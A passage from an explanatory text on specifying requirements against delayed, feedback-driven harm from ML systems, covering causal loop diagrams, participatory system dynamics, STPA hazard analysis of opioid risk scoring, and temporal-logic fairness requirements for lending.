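Counting the minuses works because each one reverses the direction of a change, so two cancel out. More hours with the companion leave fewer hours for other people (minus), fewer hours with other people make a user lonelier (minus), and a lonelier user turns to the companion more (plus). This loop has two minuses, so it is reinforcing.

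But the companion may also comfort its users. More hours with it then make a user less lonely (minus), and a less lonely user needs it less (plus, because both variables fall together), so this loop is balancing. If the comfort is immediate and the loss of friends takes months to hurt, a short trial would mostly show the balancing loop.

*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) advises teams to include every variable that matters to the problem, even if they have no data on it. Leaving a variable out amounts to assuming it has no effect.

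### Checking the policing diagram

Kang and Meira-Góes drew a hypothetical diagram of predictive policing in one neighbourhood, with four variables and five links.

| Link | Sign | Reason | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests → patrols | + | The software sends patrols where past arrests were high | A design decision, which developers can check |
| Patrols → arrests | + | Officers make arrests where they are | Plausible, but patrols might also deter crime |
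| Arrests → businesses | − | Perceived crime discourages owners | Conjecture; some owners may welcome the police |
| Businesses → economic activity | + | Businesses employ people and sell things | Close to true by definition |
| Economic activity → arrests | − | Hardship leads to more crime | Conjecture about a slow effect |

Arrests and patrols form a loop with no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Ensign and colleagues studied this loop with their urn model. A longer loop, from arrests through businesses and economic activity back to arrests, has two minus signs, so it is also reinforcing.

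The software controls only the link from arrests to patrols. In terms of K, S ⊢ R, that link belongs to the specification, and the other four are domain assumptions. If developers changed how the software assigns patrols, they could break the short loop and stop it from feeding extra arrests into the longer one. But local businesses could keep declining, because the longer loop doesn't pass through the software.

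Checking the signs is harder than counting them, because "number of arrests" stands for three things here: crimes that happen, crimes that police record, and crime that business owners perceive. Separating them makes it easier to notice a missing link. If patrols deter crime, more patrols mean less crime (minus), less crime means fewer arrests (plus), and fewer arrests mean fewer patrols (plus). This loop is balancing, and it runs alongside the reinforcing one.

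Kang and Meira-Góes suggest working with domain experts and building on existing causal models. They also suggest adding signed links to notations that requirements engineers already use, such as problem frames, which describe how the software and the parts of its environment interact.

### What a stock-and-flow model adds

A stock-and-flow model specifies which variables accumulate and how fast they fill and drain, which people judge badly by eye. In the lending example of Martin and colleagues, the number of borrowers is a stock:

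O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) dt

O₀ is the number of borrowers at the start, r is the rate at which people receive loans, p is the rate at which they pay them off, and f is the rate at which they default. In the model, p = O × x / y, where x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan.

If a bank has 1,000 borrowers with five-year loans and an 80% chance of repayment, 160 people pay off their loans each year. If the other 20% default at the same pace, another 40 leave. A bank that makes 250 loans a year would gain 50 borrowers a year at first. The total would level off at 1,250, when as many people leave as join. A causal loop diagram would show only whether each effect is positive or negative.

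The numbers can also show that the same loops affect groups differently. Martin and colleagues simulated two groups that started with the same credit score but had repayment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. They compared two changes that raised the bank's profits almost equally. Lowering the score required for a loan widened the gap between the groups, while giving people with low scores longer loans raised both groups' scores.

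Martin and colleagues blame the lower threshold for the widening gap. Yet they report that scores followed almost the same paths when the bank changed nothing, so most of the gap must have come from the original lending system. The example is deliberately simple and does not describe a real bank.

Stock-and-flow diagrams use clouds to mark the edge of the model. If borrowers who default flow into a cloud, the modeller is assuming that they have no further effect. A stakeholder who knows that these borrowers apply for loans elsewhere can challenge that assumption.

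### When affected people build the model

Those objections are most useful while the team is still deciding what problem to solve. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that affected people help build the model at this stage. In community-based system dynamics, they learn to draw and question models themselves rather than only answering a developer's questions.

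Their example of a badly defined problem is American software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had lower medical costs because they had less access to care, so the software tended not to select them even when they were seriously ill. Martin and colleagues think African American community members would probably have prevented this mistake, but they did not test the idea.

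*Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a system dynamics workshop that 70 people attended in January 2019 at the Data for Black Lives conference at MIT. Between September 2019 and January 2020, some of them met in four video calls about racial bias in medical algorithms. Besides the three organisers, eight people joined at least one call.

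In the first call, the organisers presented a causal loop diagram based on news stories and asked for criticism. They turned it into a stock-and-flow model for the second call and into a simulation for the third. In the fourth, they tested policies. Between calls, the organisers revised the model together, using the participants' comments.

In system dynamics, a group defines a problem by drawing a graph of how some variable has changed and how it ought to change. The organisers' initial variable was an algorithm's accuracy in detecting an illness. During the first call, the participants replaced this with the share of people with the illness who get effective treatment. An algorithm can become more accurate without raising that share much, for instance if patients can't afford treatment or don't trust doctors enough to accept it.

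The organisers then added trust in medical care to the model, along with memories of successful treatments and of deaths. Participants said that, in their experience, people remember bad events longer, so the organisers set the model so that deaths took twice as long to forget as successful treatments.

Trust turned out to matter for a remedy that sounds sensible, which is to collect more training data for each group until the algorithm works well enough for that group. Developers learn that the algorithm missed an illness only if the patient comes back, and patients with little trust come back less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sick people in each of two groups have a screening test:

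| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses detected | 80 | 70 |
| Illnesses missed | 20 | 30 |
| Missed patients who come back | 18 | 12 |
| Apparent detection rate | 80 of 98 (82%) | 70 of 82 (85%) |

The algorithm appears to work better for group B but actually works worse, so developers would stop collecting data for group B too soon. In Kuhlberg and colleagues' simulation, Black Americans were in the position of group B. Collecting data until the average across groups looked good enough seemed to help more than setting a separate target for each group.

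In another simulation, a campaign that raised screening rates by 15% increased the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2%. Kuhlberg and colleagues had no historical trend to compare the model with, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is sensitive to how they represented trust.

The case is good evidence that participants can change the definition of a problem, because the change happened during a call and Kuhlberg and colleagues show the graphs from before and after. It is weaker evidence that the method leads to better software. The group modelled a generic illness instead of a real product, so no developer had to act on the new definition. The study also had no comparison team working without participants, and the people who ran the calls wrote the account. They did not record participants' race, so it is unclear how many participants belonged to the group whose treatment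 was being modelled.

### Questions about chains of effects

Few development teams could spend several months on a simulation. The Sustainability Awareness Framework is a lighter method, a set of questions for interviews or group discussions. Duboc, Penzenstadler and colleagues (2020), in *Requirements Engineering for Sustainability*, define sustainability as the capacity of a system of people and technology to endure, so it covers much more than the natural environment. A panel of experts chose five topics in each of five dimensions:

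- social, including trust and equity
- individual, including health and privacy
- environmental, including energy and land use
- economic, including supply chains and innovation
- technical, including security and maintainability.

The interviewer's sheets include follow-up prompts. For instance, if someone says that the system treats everyone the same, the interviewer can ask whether people also end up with comparable outcomes. The interviewer writes down each effect and later links them into chains of cause and effect. Because people may not think of long-term effects, the interviewer also asks them to imagine that millions of people worldwide use the system for a long time.

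In *Lessons Learned from Developing a Sustainability Awareness Framework for Software Engineering*, Betz, Penzenstadler and colleagues distinguish three orders of effects. Direct, or immediate, effects come from what the system does, or from making and disposing of it. Enabling effects arise as people use the system over time. Structural effects are lasting, large-scale changes. On Mill Lane, a driver saves ten minutes, then traffic grows over several months, and eventually families may avoid living on any street that apps use as a detour.

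A team can finish a chain like this without noticing a loop. To find one, the team has to ask whether a later effect changes an earlier one, for example whether heavier traffic on Mill Lane changes how many drivers ask for the detour. Feedback is not among the 25 topics, so teams would benefit from adding this question for every effect they write down.

Duboc and colleagues tried the framework with four groups of computer science students and concluded that it suits different types of systems and helps people discuss possible effects. Betz and colleagues describe 13 rounds of development over almost a decade, in which students and companies evaluated it. They note that nobody has compared how well the various methods of this kind identify sustainability requirements.

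*Integrating Sustainability Concerns into Agile Software Development Process* (2024) describes a team that used the framework to draw a chain of effects for its labour-hire software. The team then redesigned its product backlog, the list of work still to do, so that every item includes its sustainability dimensions and effects. Developers can now see possible harms when they choose their next task, but the team would still need to turn these notes into requirements with testable limits.

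Evidence from Nigeria's pension industry is thinner. *Software Sustainability* (2022) reports that practitioners there had never treated sustainability as a quality of software, and that some thought it applied only to hardware. The study predicts that the question sheets could change their practice but does not show that they did.

Seyff and colleagues adapted a negotiation technique so that stakeholders would discuss how each requirement affects sustainability. Duboc and colleagues report that the technique prompted discussion but that stakeholders could not identify long-term effects. *Rethinking Sustainability Requirements* (2021) attributes this difficulty to a lack of information, which left participants with differing and uncertain opinions. Stakeholders may have the same difficulty with the framework's questions.

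### Language models that draft diagrams

Beginners often need a lot of practice to draw causal loop diagrams correctly, and language models might spare them some of it. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on two tasks.

The causal translation test used sentences about imaginary things with nonsense names, like "the fewer blims there are, the fewer togs there are". A language model had to turn these into signed links. The nonsense words prevented it from relying on what it already knew about the world. In the conformance test, it had to draw a diagram explaining road rage or the American Revolutionary War while following instructions, such as including at least eight feedback loops.

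| Language model | Causal translation (24 tests passed) | Conformance (18 tests passed) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.5-preview | 100% | 83.3% |
| o1 | 100% | 72.2% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 77.8% |
| deepseek-r1:32b | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| Average of all 11 | 53.4% | 66.7% |

Schoenberg and colleagues report an average of 49.6% for causal translation, but their individual scores average 53.4%. All 11 language models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

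GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 tests because it gave plus links the wrong sign when they were described as one decrease causing another. Human beginners also find these links confusing. The error is serious because one wrong sign can make a reinforcing loop, which has an even number of minus links, look like a balancing loop, which has an odd number.

Language models most often failed the conformance tests by including too few feedback loops. Users could ask for more, but the tests count loops without checking whether they exist in the world, so a model could pass by inventing eight. Schoenberg and colleagues accept that the tests are necessary but not sufficient for judging whether such tools are useful.

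They also warn that the training data may lack the views of people who write little online, including children, older adults and indigenous communities. Their tool accepts background material such as interview transcripts, so interviewing people from these groups could fill part of the gap.

Language models may be more useful for explaining diagrams to the people who should criticise them. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) describes a Google platform that translates causal loop diagrams into ordinary language and back. A Mill Lane resident could then say "people will tell their friends" without learning what the arrows mean. Someone would still need to check the translation, because a resident who can't read the diagram can't tell whether it contains the right link.

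### What a diagram leaves open

Even a diagram with every sign right shows only that a loop is possible, not how strong it is. Suppose that 10% more arrests lead to 1% fewer businesses, 1% fewer businesses to 1% less economic activity, and 1% less economic activity to 0.5% more arrests. An initial 10% rise in arrests then causes a further 0.5% rise through the longer policing loop. The total rise after all later rounds is about 10.5%, so the loop hardly matters. If each round added 90% of the previous round's rise instead of 5%, arrests would eventually double, but the diagram would be the same.

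The diagram also depends on who helps draw it. Police officers might draw the deterrence link but leave out residents who stop reporting crimes because they resent the patrols, while residents might include the drop in reporting but leave out deterrence. Affected people don't all agree with each other either, and a group of eight can't represent every patient or neighbourhood.

A diagram can include only the variables that someone present has thought of. Kuhlberg and colleagues list what they deliberately left out, including false positives and the quality of treatment, so readers can question those choices. Such a list can't include omissions that the modellers didn't notice, and a neat diagram may make people less likely to look for them.

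However, developers who draw nothing still rely on a model of the environment. Developers who write "at most 100 drivers an hour ask" for Mill Lane are assuming that saving time does not attract more drivers, but they haven't written that assumption down. If they drew a diagram, a resident could point out the missing arrow from time saved to number of drivers. Martin and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can test or improve a causal theory while it remains implicit.

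The history of system dynamics supports drawing feedback loops with stakeholders. When Forrester modelled the growth and decline of cities in *Urban Dynamics*, critics objected that the model reflected his and his collaborators' assumptions and neglected people who had lived in such places. They could identify those assumptions because he had written them down, and their objections led to methods that involve more people in building models.

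Criticism only helps if the team is willing to change the model. Making a model explicit can also be risky. Martin and colleagues warn that someone could exploit a precise model of how a marginalised group is vulnerable. For example, a diagram of how patients in pain respond when a pharmacy refuses them could help developers prevent harm, but it could also help an insurer identify patients to avoid.

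## Hazard analysis of control and feedback

A causal loop diagram shows which variables affect each other, but not who could intervene or what they would need to know. Safety engineers work this out with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Engineers have applied it to nuclear power plants and spacecraft, and a few researchers have tried it on software that causes social harm.

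### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA assumes that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because no person or mechanism adequately controls the whole system. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that is about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives this as a touchdown signal. The computer then switches off the thrusters, as it is programmed to do at touchdown, but the craft is still in the air and crashes.

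Every control loop in STPA has the same parts as this one. A controller (the computer) takes control actions (switching off the thrusters) that affect a controlled process (the descent). Feedback from the process updates the controller's process model, which is its belief about the state of the process. Controllers can also be people or organisations. Dobbe (2022) writes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it.

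A process model contains domain assumptions (the K in K, S ⊢ R) that the controller acts on. The lander's software relied on the assumption that a touchdown signal means the craft is on the ground. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, claims that nearly all serious accidents involving software over some twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Dobbe quotes this claim but gives no count of accidents to support it.

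Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is an older method that works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and follows the effects forward to possible harm. For an opioid risk score, an analyst using FMEA should quickly find that the model might give a low-risk patient a high score, or that a prescription might be missing from the database. FMEA is less suited to harm that arises while every component works.

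Making a component more reliable can make an accident worse. The textbook chapter *Safety* uses Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A relief valve makes the tank safer even if the walls are thinner.

### The four steps on opioid scoring

Biswas and colleagues suggest STPA as a starting point for requirements about feedback loops, but don't carry it out. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to an imaginary opioid scoring system modelled on those that most American states use. They had no access to a real system, so they worked from manuals, pharmacy procedures and earlier research. The example below combines the losses and hazards they identified with the loop that Biswas and colleagues describe, in which an undertreated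 patient looks for other doctors and so gets a higher score.

The first step is to identify losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Jatho and colleagues began with more than 30 losses and reduced them to five categories: death, injury or disability; unequal benefit or harm; social and economic injury; worse healthcare; and patients driven into crime or unsafe treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Their hazards include prescribing too much, prescribing too little, an inappropriately high score, and a patient giving up on the medical system.

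**The second step is to model the control structure.** The patients are the controlled process. Doctors and pharmacists control their treatment by prescribing or dispensing drugs, or refusing to. The software influences doctors and pharmacists through the score, and gets its feedback from the state's Prescription Drug Monitoring Program, a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. A doctor can also ask patients how they are, but a pharmacist who has never met the patient may have little information beyond the record.

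Drawing this structure shows that the software gets no feedback about pain. Jatho and colleagues also found that doctors and pharmacists, who are higher in the structure, are under pressure from the combined scores of all their patients. They may therefore refuse someone the most effective treatment to protect their own ratings.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** Thomas (2020) distinguishes four ways a control action can cause a hazard. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* also require the description of an unsafe control action to name the controller, the action, whether the controller took it, and the context. "Operator provides open train door command when train is moving" contains all four parts. The context matters because the same command is safe when the train is stopped at a platform.

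| Type | Software | Doctor or pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Shows no score when the patient is prone to addiction | Does not dispense when the patient is in severe pain |
| Given wrongly | Shows a high score when the extra prescriptions result from untreated pain | Prescribes a full dose when another doctor has already done so |
| Too early or too late | Reports a prescription when the next pharmacist has already dispensed | Raises the dose when the patient has already turned to illegal drugs |
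| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Still counts an old search for treatment when the patient has found a regular doctor | Ends a long-term prescription when the patient has no other treatment |

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analyst now asks why a controller would take an unsafe action. Newcomers can get stuck here, so Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure that also helps reviewers find gaps. One scenario for the pharmacist who refuses a patient in severe pain is:

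1. A doctor prescribes less than the patient needs.
2. The patient gets a second prescription from another doctor, and another pharmacy fills it.
3. The database correctly records two doctors and two pharmacies.
4. The software raises the score, as its developers intended.
5. The next pharmacist takes the score as a sign of misuse and refuses.
6. The patient searches further, or buys opioids illegally.

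No component has failed, but the pharmacist's process model of the patient is wrong.

The analyst then turns the hazards into safety constraints, conditions that must hold if the system is to avoid them. For this scenario, they might be:

- The software must not raise a score because a patient saw a new doctor or pharmacy within 60 days of a refusal or a dose reduction, until a clinician has reviewed the reason.
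- Doctors and pharmacists must not refuse or end opioid treatment because of a score until they have arranged for someone to treat the patient's pain.
- The state program must find out every three months, for a sample of refused patients, whether they are getting treatment, and must report the results to the developers.

The 60-day figure is only a starting point. The first constraint also depends on data missing from the database, which records the drugs pharmacies dispense but not the patients they refuse. This constraint could hide a patient who is collecting a dangerous quantity of opioids, so the analyst has to apply steps 3 and 4 to it as well.

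### How much of the opioid loop is known

Biswas and colleagues do not measure this loop, and their death figures are not evidence for it. They attribute more than 100,000 deaths in 2021 to opioid use disorder, but that is roughly the number of deaths from all drug overdoses. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* gives a total of 106,699 overdose deaths, most of which involved an opioid. An overdose death doesn't show that the person had an opioid use disorder or that a risk score contributed to the death.

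Some of the links have better evidence. Biswas and colleagues use the NarxCare software as their example. Its overdose score takes into account how many clinicians prescribe for a patient and how many pharmacies dispense, according to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, a study of knee replacements. So a patient who finds a second doctor can get a higher score.

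Other details of the loop look doubtful. Biswas and colleagues list payment method and crime among the software's inputs, and cash payments among the behaviours that raise a score. But the vendor, Bamboo Health, says in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, as published in July 2026, that neither payment method nor criminal history is an input. It describes a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with ten inputs from the monitoring database. The patient reports cover only drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If that is right, visiting five doctors without obtaining any drugs does not affect a patient's score, and the loop occurs only if the patient's search for a prescriber at least partly succeeds.

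It is harder to establish how often a high score leads to a refusal. Bamboo Health says that nobody should refuse medication solely because of NarxCare, and that the score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. But it has promoted the product under the title *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk*. A busy pharmacist could easily read a high score as a warning despite the company's guidance.

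The pain specialist Lynn Webster warns that overestimating risk may lead doctors to cut doses or abandon patients, which could make an overdose more likely. Anson quotes him in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, an article about a different score, made by the software company Epic. That score flagged 2,665 patients as high-risk, of whom 185 (7%) had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder within a year. It missed 92% of all patients who had either outcome. Anson mistakenly presents the 92% as the rate of false alarms, though the actual rate among flagged patients was almost the same (93%).

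Webster is not neutral on NarxCare, because he is a senior fellow at the Center for U.S. Policy, which petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2023 to take the software off the market. The center argued that NarxCare should count as a medical device and had denied patients treatment they might need, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). Anson reports that the FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, so the rejection is little evidence of whether the software does harm.

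NarxCare is still widely used. According to Bamboo Health's 2026 page, its users include more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports it in 52 of 54 monitoring programs. The higher figure may include states where Bamboo Health runs the database but doctors don't use NarxCare, a distinction the company makes.

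Outsiders have tried to check the opioid risk score by rebuilding it. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes models that approximate the score using insurance claims and California's monitoring data, and predict addiction treatment or opioid-related illness. Such a test can show how accurate a score is, but testing the feedback loop would require following patients after a refusal and comparing their later scores with those of similar patients who were not refused.

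### Who can carry out the analysis

The team that analysed opioid scoring consisted of five ML researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. Jatho and colleagues say that the sociologist's involvement was useful and that the results of any STPA depend heavily on who takes part. The team, as they describe it, included no patient, doctor or pharmacist.

They credit STPA with exposing that the system's target did not match its goal. The goal was to prevent addiction and overdoses, but in their reading the score served to reduce diversion, the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. They say they found this problem in the first steps of STPA, while earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. But those researchers had already published, so the team may have recognised a known problem rather than discovered it. The mismatch is also disputable, since Bamboo Health says the score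 compares a patient's record with those of people who died of an overdose.

Jatho and colleagues call the method repeatable, but their two case studies can't show this because only one team analysed each system. To test the claim, several teams would have to analyse the same system separately and compare the hazards they identified.

In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) asked 30 industry practitioners how they manage social and ethical risks, and collected their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The researchers conclude that the two methods could give this work an appropriate structure but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the ML industry. First reactions are weak evidence that a method works, and the researchers call for studies of efficacy. Two of the researchers, Jatho and Kroll, also worked on the opioid analysis.

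The labour STPA requires is a serious obstacle to using it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) note in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers often lack both the time and the expertise. They propose using language models for part of the work and tried this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards with help from GPT-4o. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then merged the hazards into 50, with a person checking the level of detail.

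For each hazard, they identified 10 to 15 possible safeguards with the model's help. They explored safeguards for three hazards, and took one control action through the last two steps. Even this small part of the analysis was useful, because it showed that their planned monitoring dashboard would achieve nothing unless someone checked it regularly, could spot the problems and didn't tire of the alerts.

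The published examples also show why a person has to check the output. One "hazard" is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard, not a dangerous state. One suggested safeguard, letting users rate trails to improve the recommendations, would add a feedback loop because trails with good ratings would get more visitors and then more ratings. Another hazard, recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, could help a team identify a real delayed harm, but only if someone considers the cumulative effect of many hikers as well as the effect of one.

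Hong and colleagues describe their work as a position paper. They give one worked example and did not compare its hazards with an expert's list. They warn that developers may rely too much on the language model, and that developers without safety training may produce a superficial analysis.

### When nobody is in control

STPA is easiest to apply when someone has authority over the process. But nobody has authority over drivers who tell their colleagues about Mill Lane, and people who sell opioids illegally will not comply with a safety constraint. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that a team can struggle to decide what to treat as the controller and what to treat as the controlled process.

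Dobbe answers that control can include laws, regulators, an organisation's internal rules and a culture in which people report problems, as well as direct commands. Designers should draw the boundary of the system widely enough to include conditions they can influence, and assign responsibility for the rest to institutions. On Mill Lane, for example, the town could count cars and close the street to through traffic. During the flash crash, the exchange could pause the market even though no trading firm controlled it.

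Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that the process model should have included what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health. That would have led to constraints such as a requirement for a proper way to contest the verdict.

In the Dutch case, however, the state was clearly the controller. The reply is less convincing for harms such as loneliness among users of a chatbot companion, where no institution directs people's friendships and few people would want one to. A team can constrain the chatbot but can't guarantee that its users won't be lonely. Dobbe accepts that applying these methods to AI is complex, and that they always redraw and impose power relationships. Calling patients a "controlled process" is a mild example of this.

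### Harm that builds up between actions

The table of unsafe control actions has one cell for each type of mistake, but a slow harm may not fit into any single cell. Suppose a pharmacy refuses patients with scores of 400 or more, and each additional doctor a patient sees adds 50 points. An undertreated patient who starts at 280 reaches 330 after seeing one more doctor and 380 after a second, and the pharmacy still dispenses. A third raises the score to 430, and the pharmacy refuses. An analyst who examined the first two undertreatments separately could dismiss both as minor, since the patient found help each time.

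STPA can express the problem if the analyst includes the history in the context, as in "the doctor reduces the dose when the patient has already changed doctors twice this year". But none of the four types of unsafe control action prompts the analyst to do so. Jatho and colleagues marked timing as not applicable to the risk score, and replaced "stopped too soon or applied too long" with "too low" and "too high". They listed reinforcing feedback loops as a hazard in their second case study, on facial recognition, but not in the opioid one, although they describe how refusals can drive patients to more dangerous behaviour.

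System-safety research does address slow change. Dobbe cites Jens Rasmussen, who concluded that systems tend to drift towards higher risk in predictable ways, especially when pressure to cut costs weakens their safeguards. An organisation should therefore make someone responsible for watching for early signs of danger, through audits, investigations and reports from staff. Jatho and colleagues add that their analysis shows drift is likely where doctors and pharmacists have discretion and may change how they respond to a score.

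This shows a team where to look for harm, but not how fast the harm will grow or when to act. To work that out, the team needs data or a simulation of how patients and pharmacies respond to each other.

### Hazards without likelihoods

STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is, so a team with 50 hazards doesn't get the ranking that FMEA users would normally expect. Dobbe defends this, arguing that a model that minimises the probability of error can still produce a dangerous output, and that a single number can hide many different dangerous situations without indicating how to guard against any of them. He would have designers assume that the model will fail and examine the safeguards meant to catch the failure.

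His argument is strong for the lander, because its designers can prevent the computer from switching off the thrusters at high altitude without losing anything. But with opioid scoring, a measure against one hazard can make another worse. Jatho and colleagues cite economist Angela Kilby's test of models that use data similar to those used for the real scores. Only 11% of the patients with the highest 1% of scores were true positives, and these true positives made up 37% of all the patients the model should have found.

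Among 100,000 patients, such a model would flag 1,000, of whom 110 would be true positives and 890 false alarms. It would miss about 190 other true cases. A lower threshold would find more of the 190 but also expose more patients to a wrongful refusal. STPA identifies both hazards, but a team can't choose the threshold without knowing how many people each hazard affects and how badly. Jatho and colleagues advise developers to consider how often a system enters a hazardous state, but they had to take the frequencies from Kilby.

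## Writing safety requirements that hold over time

After listing its hazards, a team still has to specify when each safety condition must hold. A bank might decide that approval rates for two groups of applicants may differ by at most five percentage points. If it checks this only once, before launch, the condition is a snapshot requirement, which covers a single state of the system and its environment. To rule out delayed harm, a requirement must cover the whole trace, which is the sequence of those states over time.

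### Measuring a whole trace

Suppose the bank records these gaps in its first six months:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The system passes the launch test but exceeds the limit in months four and five. In month six the value is exactly 0.05, which passes because the rule allows "at most 0.05". It would fail if the rule required "less than 0.05", the form She et al. use for demographic parity.

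Their simulation tool, FairSense, uses two measures of long-term unfairness. For a trace T with states s₁ to sₖ, where F(s) is the unfairness in state s (here the approval gap), they are:

MaxInc(T) = the highest F(s) on the trace − F(s₁)

AvgInc(T) = (F(s₁) + … + F(sₖ)) / k − F(s₁)

The bank's maximum increase is 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05. Its average gap is 0.045, so the average increase is 0.045 − 0.02 = 0.025. She and her colleagues suggest using the maximum to avoid severe unfairness and the average to study trends. But trends with different shapes can have the same average increase. If the gap had jumped to 0.05 in month two and stayed there, the average increase would also be 0.025, and the bank would never have broken its limit.

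Developers can add other criteria, such as how soon the system reaches a biased state (month four here) and how often it violates the requirement (twice in six months). The two increase measures can't replace a limit because they ignore the trace's starting value, so a bank with a constant gap of 0.08 scores zero on both.

### Three requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of states. It starts from conditions that are true or false in a single state, such as g ≤ 0.05, where g is the gap in the current month. Operators then extend these conditions along the trace:

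- □P ("always P") means that P is true now and in every later state.
- ◇P ("eventually P") means that P is true now or in some later state.
- ◇≤2 P means that P becomes true within two months.
- P → Q means that if P is true, Q must be true as well.

The bank could use them to write three different requirements, with g₁ for the gap at launch:

- Limit: □(g ≤ 0.05). The gap always stays within the limit.
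- Recovery: □(g > 0.05 → ◇≤2 (g ≤ 0.05)). Whenever the gap exceeds the limit, it returns within two months.
- Drift: □(g ≤ g₁ + 0.02). The gap never rises more than 0.02 above its launch value.

| Gaps over six months | Limit | Recovery | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.05 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.30, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
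| 0.08 in every month | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The limit requirement permits a slow rise that the drift requirement forbids. The drift requirement permits a large gap present from the start, which the other two forbid. The recovery requirement permits everything the limit requirement does, as well as temporary violations of any size. It permits a bank to exceed the limit for two months, comply for one and repeat this forever. To prevent that, the bank could add a ceiling, such as □(g ≤ 0.10), and a maximum number of violations per year.

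The recovery requirement needs a deadline because, without one, a bank that had exceeded the limit for ten years could still claim that the gap would eventually close, and no record could prove it wrong. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) applies a distinction from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. A violation of a safety property shows up after a finite time, whereas determining whether a liveness property holds, such as eventual recovery, requires the infinite trace. With a deadline, a monitor can check whether the gap closed in time.

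Measured gaps also vary by chance. Suppose 1,250 people from each group apply every month and the bank approves half of them, treating both groups identically. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it exceeds 0.05 in about 1.2% of months. Over five years, slightly more than half of such banks would break the limit requirement at least once without treating anyone unfairly.

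### Requirements about other requirements

One way to allow for occasional failures is to write a second requirement about how often the first may fail. *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2010) calls this an awareness requirement and gives ten for an ambulance dispatch system. The same types would suit the bank.

| What the requirement is about | Ambulance dispatch | Lending (invented) |
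|---|---|---|
| Every single case | Entering emergency information never fails | The gap never exceeds 0.10 |
| A success rate | Searches of the call database succeed 95% of the time each week | The gap stays within 0.05 in 10 of every 12 months |
| A trend | A monthly success rate does not fall three times in a row | The gap does not rise three times in a row |
| A domain assumption | Communication networks work 99% of the time | At most 5% of defaults lower a score by more than 150 points |
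| Another awareness requirement | The weekly search target has a 75% success rate each month | The trend requirement fails at most once a year |

The trend type looks the most useful for slow harm, but it needs careful tuning. The requirement in the table gives no early warning, because the bank's gap rises for the third time in a row in month four, the same month it breaks the limit. A rule against two rises in a row would give a warning in month three, but it would also cause more false alarms. Random variation alone produces two rises in a row in one of every six three-month periods, compared with three rises in a row in one of every 24 four-month periods.

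Souza and colleagues translated the common patterns into a formal language and generated a runtime monitor from them. They tested each pattern on cases in which it held, failed or was still undecided, and the monitor was right every time. The tests show that software can check such requirements, but they did not examine how well anyone responds to the results. Diagnosing a failure and choosing a response were still proposals.

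One of their proposed responses, relaxing a target after the system misses it, would be risky for slow harm. Their system should get 60% of ambulances to the scene within 10 minutes and 80% within 15, and it alerts all users when it misses these targets. To avoid repeated alerts, a further requirement lowers the targets to 50% and 70% after a failure. If the bank similarly raised its limit by 0.02 after the violation in month four, the gap of 0.07 in month five would pass, and the requirement would loosen as the harm grew.

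### Writing assumptions so that someone can check them

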